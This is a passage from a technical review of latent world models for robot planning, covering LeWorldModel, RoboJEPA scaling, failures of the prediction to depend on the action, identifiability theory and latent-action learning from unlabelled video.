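where $Z$ is a batch of representations and $\lambda$ is normally 0.1. SIGReg, short for sketched isotropic Gaussian regulariser, comes from earlier work by Balestriero and LeCun. It is small when the representations form a round Gaussian cloud, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

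Checking this directly would be difficult because each representation has 192 numbers. SIGReg instead checks many one-dimensional projections. It draws a random direction $u$ of length 1 and reduces each representation $z_n$ to a single number, $h_n = u \cdot z_n$. It then measures how far the $N$ resulting numbers are from a standard bell curve, repeats this for 1,024 directions and averages the results. The measure for one direction is the Epps–Pulley statistic,

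$$T(h) = \int w(t)\, \left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{i t h_n} - e^{-t^2/2} \right|^2 dt .$$

The average inside the bars is the characteristic function of the sample, which encodes its whole distribution. The term $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of the standard normal distribution, and $w(t)$ gives less weight to large $t$.

If the encoder collapses and maps every frame to $c$, all the $h_n$ are the same number and the average has length 1 at every $t$. At $t = 2$ the bell curve's value is 0.135, so the average differs from it by at least 0.865 whatever $c$ is. Shrinking the representation towards zero is penalized for the same reason. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a distribution whose projections all match those of the Gaussian must be that Gaussian. The guarantee against collapse is exact only in the limit of infinitely many directions, but Maes and colleagues found that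 the number of directions had little effect on planning.

The model has about 15 million parameters, 5 million in the encoder and 10 million in the predictor, and trains in a few hours on one GPU. It receives only frames and actions, without rewards, proprioception or privileged state.

Maes and colleagues present $\lambda$ as the only setting that needs tuning. On Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, success stayed above 80% for every $\lambda$ they tried between 0.01 and 0.2. But success also depended on the predictor's size and its use of dropout, which switches off a random tenth of its units at each training step. Success fell from 96% to 78% without dropout, and from 96% to 87% with a larger predictor.

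### LeWorldModel's planning scores

Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with DINO-WM and PLDM on four simulated tasks. In each trial, they took a start and a goal image 25 steps apart in the same recorded episode and gave the agent 50 steps to reach the goal, so the comparison covers short tasks in familiar surroundings.

On Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of trials, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%, averaged over three training runs and 50 start–goal pairs. LeWorldModel outperformed DINO-WM even when DINO-WM also received proprioception, and it beat both systems on Reacher, in which a two-joint arm must match a target configuration. DINO-WM did slightly better on OGBench-Cube, a three-dimensional scene with a robot arm and a cube. Maes and colleagues suggest that richer images make it harder to train an encoder from scratch. LeWorldModel lost to both systems on Two-Room, the simplest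 task, in which a dot must pass through a door into the next room.

LeWorldModel's 18-point lead over PLDM on Push-T probably overstates the benefit of the simpler loss. Maes and colleagues chose PLDM's loss weights by testing 256 combinations on Push-T and used the same weights for all four tasks, whereas PLDM's developers had tuned them separately for each environment. Two of the chosen weights were zero, including the one for inverse dynamics. The lead also shrank to 4 points (84% versus 80%) when the planner improved its actions with Adam, a gradient-based method, instead of sampling many sequences. LeCun co-authored the papers on all three systems, so the comparison is not independent.

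### What the representation contains

Maes and colleagues tested what the model had learned by training probes, small networks that estimate physical quantities from a representation. The probes need the simulator's true values as training targets, but this privileged state is used only to check the finished model. The table gives the correlation between the nonlinear probes' estimates and the true values.

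| Quantity | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: block position | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Push-T: block angle | 0.990 | 0.972 | 0.995 |
| OGBench-Cube: cube position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| OGBench-Cube: gripper position | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| OGBench-Cube: gripper rotation (yaw) | 0.213 | 0.117 | 0.917 |
| OGBench-Cube: cube rotation (yaw) | 0.164 | 0.106 | 0.304 |

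LeWorldModel preserves positions almost perfectly but loses most information about rotation in the three-dimensional scene. The OGBench-Cube task requires moving the cube to a certain place, so the planning score would hardly reflect this loss, though the score on a task that required turning the cube might.

The probe results also complicate the explanation for Two-Room. Maes and colleagues suggest that a scene with only two degrees of freedom, the dot's horizontal and vertical position, fits badly into a round Gaussian distribution in 192 dimensions. Yet a linear probe recovers the dot's position from LeWorldModel with a correlation of 0.996, the same as for PLDM. DINO-WM planned better than LeWorldModel even though its linear probe reached only 0.824. LeWorldModel's representation therefore contains the position, but the planner compares whole vectors. If position accounts for a small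 share of the distance between them, a state that is close to the goal in the representation may be far from it in the room. Maes and colleagues also mention errors in the predictor as a possible cause.

When Maes and colleagues also trained LeWorldModel to reconstruct images, by adding a decoder and a reconstruction loss, its success rate on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. They suggest that reconstruction makes the encoder store visual detail that control does not need. The evidence comes from only one visually simple task, and success rates across the three runs with the decoder had a spread of 7.5 points.

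### RoboJEPA and scale

LeWorldModel is tiny, and V-JEPA 2-AC comes in one size. In *RoboJEPA* (Meta, October 2026), Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues studied how scale affects this kind of predictor. They trained versions with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot. The data cover 6,692 hours of robot operation, about a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC used. Counting each camera separately gives 15,022 hours of video. The predictor again receives proprioception and is trained with a loss that combines teacher forcing with a rollout.

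The encoder is a frozen V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2. Zholus and colleagues started with V-JEPA 2, but the predictor often collapsed beyond a certain size even though the encoder was frozen, so a fixed target does not guarantee stable training. They suspect V-JEPA 2.1 works better because it preserves more local detail, such as depth and the outlines of objects. They base this on published benchmark scores rather than a controlled test.

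To measure prediction quality, they started the model at a random moment in a recording it had not trained on, gave it the recorded actions for the next nine steps, and averaged the absolute error of the representations it predicted. The lowest error at each level of training compute followed

$$L(C) = E + A\, C^{\,\alpha - \gamma \ln C} .$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and $L(C)$ is the rollout error. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and $A$ sets the scale of the reducible error, $L - E$. An ordinary power law has a constant exponent $\alpha$. The extra term $\gamma \ln C$ lets the exponent change with compute, so the plot of $\ln(L - E)$ against $\ln C$ is a parabola instead of a straight line. With the values fitted on Droid ($\alpha = 1.91$, $\gamma = 0.023$), ten times more compute cuts the reducible error by a little under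 half starting from $10^{20}$ operations, and by about two-thirds starting from $10^{22}$.

However, there is little error left to cut. The fitted $E$ on Droid is 0.218, more than nine-tenths of the total error at $10^{22}$ operations. Zholus and colleagues conclude that the models are close to saturation on their current data, and that further progress will probably need more varied recordings.

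They fitted the curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters and tested it on models with 4 and 8 billion. On Droid, its average error was 0.0006, compared with 0.0020 for an ordinary power law. The curve extrapolates well, but the test is not fully independent, because they chose the formula from four candidates by how well each one predicted the same large models.

Zholus and colleagues call rollout error a strong predictor of planning success. In simulated kitchens, both improved with compute on two easy tasks, moving the gripper to a target and doing so while holding an object. On a harder task, reaching around an appliance, the link was weak, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. They attribute this to training on rollouts of only two steps. When they repeated the final phase of training with ten-step rollouts, scores on the task rose much more regularly with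 compute, and $E$ fell as well. $E$ therefore reflects a limit of one training method rather than of the problem. The new final phase also used sharper images, so the longer rollouts may not account for all of the improvement.

The correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems. More compute both lowers the error and improves the plans, so the two will be correlated across models of very different sizes even if the error can't show which of two similar models plans better. On three of the four simulated tasks, the fitted planning curves also leave out checkpoints that scored well below the trend.

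In tests on a real Franka arm, the planner received a single image of the desired end state. For comparison, Zholus and colleagues ran two vision-language-action models, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22M | 30 | 2 | 17 |
| RoboJEPA, 50M | 30 | 8 | 13 |
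| RoboJEPA, 100M | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| RoboJEPA, 300M | 37 | 18 | 17 |
| RoboJEPA, 1B | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| RoboJEPA, 2B | 43 | 40 | 31 |
| RoboJEPA, 4B | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| RoboJEPA, 8B | 67 | 50 | 27 |
| π0-FAST (text instruction) | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| π0.5 (text instruction) | 5 | 0 | 53 |

Larger models are clearly better at grasping and lifting. According to Zholus and colleagues, small models often open the gripper by accident and drop the object. The trend is much weaker for pick and place, where the 8-billion-parameter model fails almost three times out of four. Differences between neighbouring sizes mean little. The paper reports 30 attempts per task for each model, which would put 60% and 67% only two attempts apart, although some of the lifting figures, such as 2%, cannot come from 30 attempts. The two policies beat every RoboJEPA model at pick and place, but did worse than all of them at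 grasping, and worse at lifting than those with 100 million parameters or more. Because the policies worked from text instead of an image and were trained differently, Zholus and colleagues treat them as context rather than a direct comparison.

### When several futures are possible

LeWorldModel, V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA are all deterministic, so they output one predicted representation for each action. Suppose again that a gust sends the point from 5 to either 4 or 6, and that the representation is simply the position. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average, 5. A pixel model would produce a visible blur here, but this prediction looks like an ordinary state. If the goal image shows the point at 5, a planner will rate the action as ideal, although the point never lands there.

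The absolute error used in V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA trains the model to predict the median instead of the mean. If the point lands at 6 in 70% of cases, the model predicts 6, and the prediction doesn't reflect the other 30%. With a realistic encoder, a prediction between two outcomes may be a vector that no real frame would produce.

An encoder trained together with the predictor can also reduce the prediction error by leaving out whatever the predictor cannot predict. This is helpful for details such as blades of grass, but harmful if the unpredictable part is whether a cup slips out of the gripper. The prediction loss does not distinguish between the two cases.

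Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, proposes that the model predict a probability distribution over future representations. Squared error already implies one, because

$$-\ln \mathcal{N}(z;\, \hat z,\, \sigma^2 I) = \frac{\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

so minimising it amounts to fitting a Gaussian whose width $\sigma$ is fixed in advance. Such a model learns where the centre is but not how uncertain it should be. Variational JEPA learns the distribution itself, using a likelihood term and a KL term. PlaNet's state-space model is also probabilistic, but it has to reconstruct images during training, and variational JEPA does not. A planner could then sample several futures for the same action and see how far apart they are. In an extension called Bayesian JEPA, Huang multiplies the learned distribution by a second one that expresses a goal or a physical constraint, which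 favours futures that are both likely and acceptable.

Huang tested the idea on a toy linear system with strong random distractions, a much simpler setting than a robot handling objects. The two new models filtered out the distractions, while the comparison models that reconstruct observations did not. For a robot, the form of the predicted distribution would also matter. A single Gaussian fitted to the gust has its centre at 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Its spread correctly reflects the uncertainty, but 5 is still the most likely position. Representing 4 and 6 as separate outcomes requires a distribution with two peaks, such as the mixture that Ha and Schmidhuber used.

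## Keeping the prediction dependent on the action

A model that receives the action can still learn to ignore it. Suppose the recording of the point on the line contains only steps of $+1$. The rules $x' = x + a$ and $x' = x + 1$ both fit it perfectly, so the prediction error gives no reason to prefer either. A planner that uses $x' = x + 1$ predicts the same outcome for every action, so all plans get the same score and the planner's choice is arbitrary.

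Recording more than one action does not necessarily make the prediction depend on the action. Suppose an operator always steps towards the middle of the strip, at 50. The recording contains many steps in both directions, and the point visits every position, but the rule "the point moves one step towards 50" still has zero error because the position determines the action. A model that learned this rule would predict that a point at 20 moves to 21 even when the action is a step to the left.

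### Narrow behaviour in the training data

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe the general case. If a behaviour policy $\pi$ chose the recorded actions, the average transition in the data is

$$p^{\pi}(o_{t+1} \mid o_t) = \int p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a)\, \pi(a \mid o_t)\, da .$$

When the policy nearly always makes the same choice in a given situation, a model can fit the data by predicting the average outcome for that situation, as in video prediction without actions. Its action input then has almost no effect. Testing on held-out recordings from the same policy does not reveal the problem.

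Nam and colleagues looked for the problem by training models on expert recordings of four simulated tasks and then changing the goals. In Push-T, for example, the experts approach the block and push it, whereas the variant Avoid-T requires the agent to reach a corner without touching the block. Statistical checks confirmed that the positions and actions in each variant were individually common in the training data, but their combinations were rare.

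The table shows planning success in per cent, averaged over three seeds. SMWM, the Sensorimotor World Model, has nearly the same architecture as LeWorldModel but prevents representation collapse with an inverse-dynamics loss. The last column shows results for a predictor of the same type as LeWorldModel's that receives privileged state instead of images.

| Task | LeWorldModel | SMWM | DINO-WM | Predictor with privileged state |
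|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 85 | 85 | 74 | 93 |
| Avoid-T (stay clear of the block) | 27 | 85 | 11 | 100 |
| Stack-T (place the block the other way round) | 46 | 32 | 41 | 71 |
| Anti-goal (push the block away from the target) | 57 | 51 | 42 | 81 |
| Cube (training task) | 31 | 73 | 60 | 30 |
| Cube-Hop (move the gripper, leave the cube) | 7 | 75 | 89 | 95 |
| Cube-Diagonal (grasp the cube by its edges) | 27 | 52 | 55 | 19 |

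The predictor with privileged state (last column) learned from the same narrow recordings and still solved every Avoid-T trial, so the recordings contained enough information about free movement. LeWorldModel's failure on Avoid-T must therefore come at least partly from its representation. As Nam and colleagues point out, unfamiliar combinations of positions also produce unfamiliar images, which the encoder may misread. But privileged state was not enough on tasks that involve contact. Success fell from 93% to 71% on Stack-T, and the one-step prediction error grew to 476 times its very small value on Push-T.

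Nam and colleagues also gave a model the same frame with nine different actions and measured how much its internal representations changed. In all four training tasks, the representations changed less in situations where the experts' goal left them little choice of action. We would expect this from a model that partly ignores the action. However, they did not compare the changes with the real outcomes, and a small change can be correct if the actions have similar effects.

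They argue that recording every combination is unrealistic and may be unnecessary if a model learns separate rules that each involve few variables. In free space, the agent's next position depends only on its current position and the action, so a model that has learned this rule can reuse it wherever the block is. During contact, the rule also involves the block. They do not test a remedy of their own, and how to make a model find such rules from recordings remains an open problem.

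### When little of the frame moves

A model can also fail to capture the action's effect even when the behaviour in its data is varied, because the moving objects contribute too little to the loss. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated benchmark called SLIM, in which a small disc must push one of several small objects into a coloured zone. The training data came from six kinds of scripted manoeuvre, none of which depended on the goal. Under random actions, 0.37% of the image changes per prediction step, compared with 0.64% in Push-T, mainly because the disc seldom hits anything. In the paper's tests, LeWorldModel succeeded in 98% of trials on Push-T but in only 3 of 1,200 on SLIM.

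The encoder had left out both the disc and the objects. A probe's estimate of the disc's position was off by 163 pixels on average, about the same error as always guessing the mean position. Over ten steps, the model's predictions were no better than repeating the current representation. The prediction loss permits this because a representation that leaves out everything that moves is easy to predict. LeWorldModel's Gaussian regulariser requires the representations to vary across the data, but fixed differences between scenes, such as the positions of the coloured zones, could supply that variation.

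Strohm and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the simulation. Doubling the objects' radius left the fraction of the image that changes at 0.36%, and LeWorldModel failed all 400 trials. Making the objects lighter and the disc larger and faster raised the fraction to 1.10% in one version, where success rose to 10%, and to 1.65% in another, where it rose to 53%. No single threshold applies to every environment, since LeWorldModel handles Push-T well even though the fraction there is only 0.57% in this comparison. Both successful versions changed the disc and the objects together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

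### What the identifiability theorem proves

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, ask when training on prediction error must recover both the true state and the effect of the action. They assume that the true state $x_t$ consists of $d$ numbers and changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B a_t + \xi_t ,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices and $\xi_t$ is random noise. The theorem's other assumptions are, in plain words:

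- States, actions and noise follow Gaussian distributions, and the distribution of states stays the same over time.
- Each image determines the state completely, so nothing is hidden.
- The encoder outputs exactly $d$ numbers, and these follow a standard Gaussian distribution.
- The predictor is flexible enough to make the best possible prediction, and training finds the lowest possible loss with unlimited data.

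Two further conditions are then sufficient. Let $R$ be the covariance of $Ax_t + Ba_t$, the predictable part of the next state. The first condition, on the state, is that the smallest eigenvalue of $R$ exceeds the square of its largest. Suppose one coordinate of the state is 90% predictable and another 50%. A nonlinear function of the first coordinate can be up to 81% predictable, so the proof does not rule out that the encoder stores such a function in place of the second coordinate. If the second were 85% predictable, the condition would hold.

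The other condition is that the recorded action must still vary in every direction once the state is known, so the smallest remaining variance, $\rho$, must be greater than zero. For the operator who always steps towards 50, $\rho = 0$.

If both conditions hold, the best encoder $f$ and predictor $g$ satisfy

$$f(o_t) = Q x_t, \qquad g(f(o_t), a) = Q(Ax_t + Ba)$$

for every action $a$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. This leaves distances unchanged, so it does not affect a planner that measures the distance to a goal.

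In theory, any variation in the actions is enough. In practice, a small amount gives weak protection, as the point on the line shows. Let the recorded action be the operator's usual choice $\mu(x)$ plus random noise with variance $\rho$, and consider the wrong predictors

$$g_D(x,a) = x + a + D\,\bigl(a - \mu(x)\bigr).$$

On the recorded data, the extra squared error is $D^2\rho$. If a planner tries actions with variance 1 around the same average, it is $D^2$. At $D = -1$ the prediction becomes $x + \mu(x)$, which ignores the action. With $\rho = 0.01$, this adds only 0.01 to the training loss but 1 to the squared error on the planner's actions, a hundred times as much. The paper proves that an amplification of $1/\rho$ is possible in general, but not that training will find such a bad predictor.

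Zhang, Guan and colleagues found the expected pattern in synthetic systems with four kinds of nonlinear observation. They reduced the variation in the action at each state while keeping the overall distribution of actions the same. With no variation left, the model predicted the results of recorded actions accurately but those of other actions badly. Planning errors fell sharply as the variation increased.

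The theorem does not cover contact, where the effect of an action changes abruptly, or scenes with hidden objects. It also gives no guarantee when data is limited, and it concerns only the average next state, not the full range of outcomes. LeWorldModel also departs from the theorem's assumptions because its representation has 192 numbers regardless of how many the true state has. Its failure on SLIM therefore does not contradict the theorem.

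### Comparing the remedies

Success rates are comparable only within a paper. On the ordinary Push-T task, for example, Nam and colleagues measured 85% for LeWorldModel, whereas Strohm and colleagues measured 98%, but only 53% when the plans were twice as long.

The most direct remedy for narrow behaviour is to record more varied actions. Beyond the synthetic experiments, IRASim provides some support for this, since its predictions helped a block-pushing policy only after training on recordings that included failures. But it is hard to know what to record. As Nam and colleagues note, even a mixture of several policies may miss important combinations, and users of an existing dataset may have no way to collect more. SLIM also shows that varied behaviour is not enough when the encoder discards its effects.

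An inverse-dynamics loss acts on the encoder. Strohm and colleagues added a small network $q$ that has to recover the action from two successive representations,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \lVert q(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2 + \lVert q(z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2 ,$$

once with the real next representation and once with the predicted one. They kept LeWorldModel's other losses and removed $q$ after training. Success on SLIM rose from 0.3% to 35%. Most of this came from trials that only required moving the disc, where success reached 99%. On the second-hardest of four difficulty levels, the model succeeded in 16% of trials, and a policy that ignored the goal succeeded in none. On the hardest level it always failed.

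Training with the actions shuffled between examples removed the gain, so the extra network alone does not explain it. Most of the improvement came from the term with the real next representation, which gave 30% on its own, compared with 1% for the term with the predicted representation.

This loss cannot replace missing data. When the operator always steps towards 50, $q$ can work out the action from the first frame alone, so the loss can be minimized without using the second frame. The AnyGoal results are consistent with this limit. SMWM's success rate held on Avoid-T, where privileged state also solved the problem, but fell from 85% to 32% on Stack-T.

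*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines inverse dynamics with a second network that estimates the physical state from two successive representations. This network is trained to match the simulator's full state, including velocities where the task provides them. The training data must therefore include that state, although the planner does not need it. The other remedies compared here require only frames and actions.

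| Success rate in per cent | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel (published figures) | 87 | 86 | 96 | 74 |
| Inverse dynamics alone | 94 | 63 | 83 | 85 |
| Inverse dynamics and physical state | 100 | 85 | 98 | 87 |

Adding the physical state to inverse dynamics improved results on all four tasks, by 22 points on Reacher but only 2 on OGBench-Cube. Inverse dynamics alone did worse than LeWorldModel on Reacher and Push-T. Liu and colleagues used inverse dynamics in place of the Gaussian regulariser, whereas Strohm and colleagues used both, which may explain part of the difference.

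*DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026), short for Decomposed World Model, separates the changes an action causes from those that would have happened anyway. Suppose a steady wind moves the point by 2 at every step, so that $x' = x + a + 2$. The 2 is the "world effect", and the action accounts for the rest of the change. During training, a second output of the model has to stay the same when the action is swapped but differ between situations. Another loss discourages overlap between this output and the rest of the prediction.

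On three standard tasks with gravity or a steady drift added, LeWorldModel's success rates were 32%, 60% and 60%, and DWM raised them to 44%, 71% and 77%. Adding recordings in which the agent did nothing did not help LeWorldModel, which scored 30% instead of 32% on the Push-T version.

DWM seems to have corrected inaccurate predictions rather than restored a lost dependence on the action. On the Push-T version, LeWorldModel's predictions already varied with the action about as much as DWM's, but its one-step error was nearly ten times as large. The extra losses also do not force the second output to equal the true world effect, because any description of the situation that does not depend on the action could satisfy them.

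Zoabi, Ali and Wolf (2026), in *Hamiltonian JEPA*, build the dependence into the predictor. A fixed projection reduces the 192-number representation to a control state $s_t$ of 32 to 192 numbers, depending on the task, and the planner compares only control states. The predictor has the form

$$\hat s_{t+1} = s_t + p(s_t, s_t - s_{t-1}) + G_t a_t .$$

The function $p$ describes motion that does not depend on the current action, using an energy and a friction term borrowed from mechanics. The columns of the matrix $G_t$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so changing the action by one unit always moves the prediction by one unit. The prediction therefore always depends on the action, but the predicted effect can still be wrong. In a recording that contains only $a = +1$, the rule $x' = x + 2 - a$ has this form and fits perfectly, although it reverses the effect of the action. The fixed length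 also prevents the model from directly adjusting the strength of the action's effect to the situation, which Zoabi and colleagues list as a limitation.

Another loss uses $G_t$ in reverse to recover the action from the observed change. This is mathematically equivalent to weighting prediction errors more heavily in the directions that the action affects. Removing this loss lowered success on Push-T from 93% to 75%.

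In the main comparison, Hamiltonian JEPA reached 92% success on OGBench-Cube, against 64% for LeWorldModel, and 90% on Push-T, against 85%. On Push-T the control state was as wide as the full representation, so a smaller control state cannot explain that result. On OGBench-Cube, a control state of 32 numbers worked better than one of 192 in a smaller test. The method also trains on five-step rollouts, and with one-step training its success on Push-T was 34%.

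### A test with the frame held fixed

Anyone with a simulator that can return to a saved state can check whether a model has learned the effect of actions. The test starts from one frame and applies several actions from the recorded range, such as the nine combinations of left, right or no movement with up, down or no movement. After each action, the tester encodes the real next frame as $z^{(i)}$, restores the saved state and tries the next action. The model predicts $\hat z^{(i)}$ from the same starting frame. With $\bar z$ as the average of the real results, a suitable score is

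$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert \hat z^{(i)} - z^{(i)} \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert z^{(i)} - \bar z \rVert^2} .$$

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ignores the action cannot score above 0. For example, steps of $-1$ and $+1$ take a point at 20 to 19 and 21. A model that always predicts 20 scores 0, and one that always predicts 21 scores $-1$. The starting frames should include situations where the behaviour policy nearly always did the same thing, because a high average over ordinary frames could hide a failure in them. On a real robot, someone has to put the objects back before each action, so the comparison will be less exact.

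The score can mislead if the encoder has dropped the moving objects, as on SLIM. The real results then have almost identical representations, and the score depends on tiny differences that may have nothing to do with the objects. A probe for the objects' positions would reveal this.

A tester can measure how much the predictions vary with the action even without a simulator. Strohm and colleagues divided this variation by the average squared size of the predicted change. Of the models they trained, all those with a ratio below about 0.05 failed at planning, while those above it had success rates from 1% to 83%.

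## Learning from frame pairs with no recorded action

PlaNet, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel all train on recordings that include the actions, but most video doesn't include them. A cooking video, for example, shows how the hands moved but contains no motor commands. Engineers have two main ways to use such unlabelled frame pairs. They can estimate the missing actions with a model trained on a small labelled set, or they can train a model to learn a code for whatever changed between the frames and find out later which real actions the codes correspond to.

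### Estimating the missing actions

Engineers train an inverse-dynamics model on the labelled pairs and use it to estimate the actions in the unlabelled ones. They then train a forward model or a policy, treating the estimates as recorded actions. For the point on the line, a few labelled steps are enough to learn the rule $a_t = x_{t+1} - x_t$, which correctly labels all the remaining steps away from the wall. At the wall, several actions lead to the same frame, so the label is only a guess.

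*Learning to Act without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) describes several such systems, including VPT, which learned to play Minecraft from web footage labelled in this way. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which labels for 10% of the trajectories were enough to match the results of full labelling. VPT and the work by Zheng and colleagues trained policies, but a world model can use the same labels.

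An inverse model's action estimates are reliable only for actions and surroundings like those in its labelled set. When the background videos were unfamiliar, Nikulin and colleagues' inverse model predicted actions less accurately than a model that had also learned from unlabelled recordings. In *AdaWorld*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also point out that it is hard to define one action format for many environments. A game controller, a robot arm and a human hand have no common list of actions.

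### Why the code must be narrow

Latent-action methods avoid the need for a common list. They train two networks together,

$$u_t = q(o_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad \hat o_{t+1} = g(o_t, u_t), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1} \rVert^2 .$$

The inverse model $q$ receives both frames and outputs a code $u_t$, the latent action. The forward model $g$ predicts the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. Neither network receives a real action.

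If nothing limits the code, it can contain all the information needed to produce the next frame. Suppose the point takes random steps of $+1$ and $-1$ on its strip of a hundred pixels. The inverse model can output the new position, $u = x'$, and the forward model can light up pixel $u$ without using the earlier frame. The loss is zero, but the codes do not describe actions. Code 21 means a step to the right if the point was at 20 and a step to the left if it was at 22. Restricting the code to a single number does not help, because one number can hold the position.

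The restriction has to limit how much information the code can carry. Specifying one of a hundred positions takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, while specifying one of two steps takes 1 bit. Two codes, A and B, therefore cannot store the position, but they are enough for perfect prediction because the forward model already has the old position and is missing only the direction of the step.

The codes may still mean different things in different places. A could stand for "right" at position 20 and "left" at position 21, and the loss would be zero as long as the forward model learned the same convention. The strip has 98 positions away from its ends, so there are $2^{98}$ such conventions, and only two of them are the same everywhere. In practice, researchers rely on networks' tendency to learn simple rules. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) proves that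 a version of the method with an entropy penalty recovers suitable action codes only under certain conditions.

A short list of allowed codes is one way to limit information. Another is to add noise to a continuous code and penalise the information that gets through, using the term

$$\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(u_t \mid o_t, o_{t+1})\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

Averaged over the data, the KL divergence must be at least $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats if the code identifies the position, but only $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ nats if it identifies the step. The KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, therefore favours a code that identifies the step. If $\beta$ is too large, the code carries no information and the model becomes a video predictor without actions.

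Copying seems to be less of a danger with real images than this argument suggests. Nikulin and colleagues found no sign of it even without a list of allowed codes. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* by splicing unrelated videos together. A model that copied the next frame would predict the first frame after a cut as well as any other, but the error at least doubled there in all six models. The models with the widest codes could reconstruct a little of the new scene, but very poorly.

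### LAPO and Genie

Schmidt and Jiang's system, LAPO, learned from about 8 million frames of Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. The players were trained programs, so the researchers could compare the codes with the true actions afterwards. In many of the games, the codes formed clusters that closely matched the true actions.

They then trained a policy to predict the code from the current frame, and a small decoder to turn codes into game actions. With fewer than 256 labelled transitions for the decoder, the policy matched one trained from scratch with 4 million steps of reinforcement learning. More labels helped only up to a point, probably because the decoder received only the code, not the frame, and the same code could stand for different actions in different situations. When the policy was also trained in the games for 4 million steps, it reached the experts'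 level, while training from scratch reached 44% of that level. Schmidt and Jiang used LAPO's forward model to learn the codes and did not plan with it.

In Google DeepMind's *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the forward model is the main product. It was trained on 30,000 hours of web videos of two-dimensional platform games, with only eight codes. A player supplies a starting image and picks a code at each step, and the model generates the next frame. Players have to discover what each code does, but each code has the same effect from scene to scene.

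To test whether the codes were useful for control, Bruce and colleagues used them to label expert videos of the platform game CoinRun, then trained a policy on the labelled videos. With 200 expert samples with recorded actions to map the codes to real actions, the policy scored as well as one trained on the experts' true actions. The policy played the real game, so its score is little evidence of the quality of the generated worlds. Genie generated about one frame per second and had a memory of 16 frames.

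### AdaWorld

Gao and colleagues tested planning directly with AdaWorld, which they trained on about 2 billion frames of robots, human activity and more than a thousand game environments. AdaWorld uses continuous codes limited by noise, and a separate diffusion model learns to generate frames from them.

For a new environment, they recorded 100 examples of each real action, averaged the codes inferred from each action's examples, and used the average as that action's code. They then fine-tuned the model on the same examples. In four Procgen games with four actions each, this took 400 labelled steps per scene. The planner had to reach the state shown in a goal image within 20 steps.

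| World model used by the planner | Average success rate in per cent |
|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 26 |
| Pretrained without latent actions, then fine-tuned | 26 |
| AdaWorld, averaged codes only | 45 |
| AdaWorld, fine-tuned | 57 |
| The real game | 81 |

The third row involved no further training of the network, so the model must already have learned effects that matched the games' actions. But the pretraining videos included Procgen, so these games are less new than they sound. On simulated robot tasks, the planner's success rate with AdaWorld was about 22% of its rate with the true simulator, compared with 5% for the model pretrained without latent actions.

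Gao and colleagues also compared continuous codes with a list of eight codes, as in Genie. Using videos of simulated robot tasks, they took the codes from one video and applied them to another scene. Viewers judged that the action had carried over in 70.5% of cases with continuous codes and 3.5% with the list. The choice mattered much less after fine-tuning on labelled examples. On Minecraft, accuracy was 21.6 decibels with continuous codes, 21.3 with the list and 19.4 without latent actions during pretraining.

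### Training on labelled and unlabelled recordings together

The systems above learn their codes first and connect them to real actions afterwards. *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories* (Alles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does both at once. Its world model, LAWM, infers the code from the recorded action if there is one and from the next observation otherwise. Both kinds of recording train the same forward model and the same decoder from codes to actions.

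The tests used three simulated walking and balancing tasks, with four datasets for each. Each dataset had 2,000 trajectories of 500 steps, with action labels for 5% of the steps, or 50,000. A policy then learned inside the model. The table gives average normalised scores.

| Learning method | Labelled 5% only | With the unlabelled 95% | All actions labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained directly on the recordings | 33.5 | 43.8 (actions estimated by inverse dynamics) | 49.2 |
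| Policy trained in a latent-action world model | 45.9 | 62.4 (LAWM) | 63.3 |

On average, LAWM recovered nearly all of the benefit of full labelling, whereas estimated actions recovered about two-thirds. The two methods also differ in how the policy learns, so this comparison does not show which way of using unlabelled data is better. Some individual results reverse the order of the averages. On expert recordings of a running task, LAWM scored 52, while its counterpart that used only labelled data scored 69 and the policy with estimated actions scored 86.

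The setting was also easier than learning from video. The models received the full state of the simulated body instead of images, and all recordings included rewards, which web videos lack.

### From codes to motor commands

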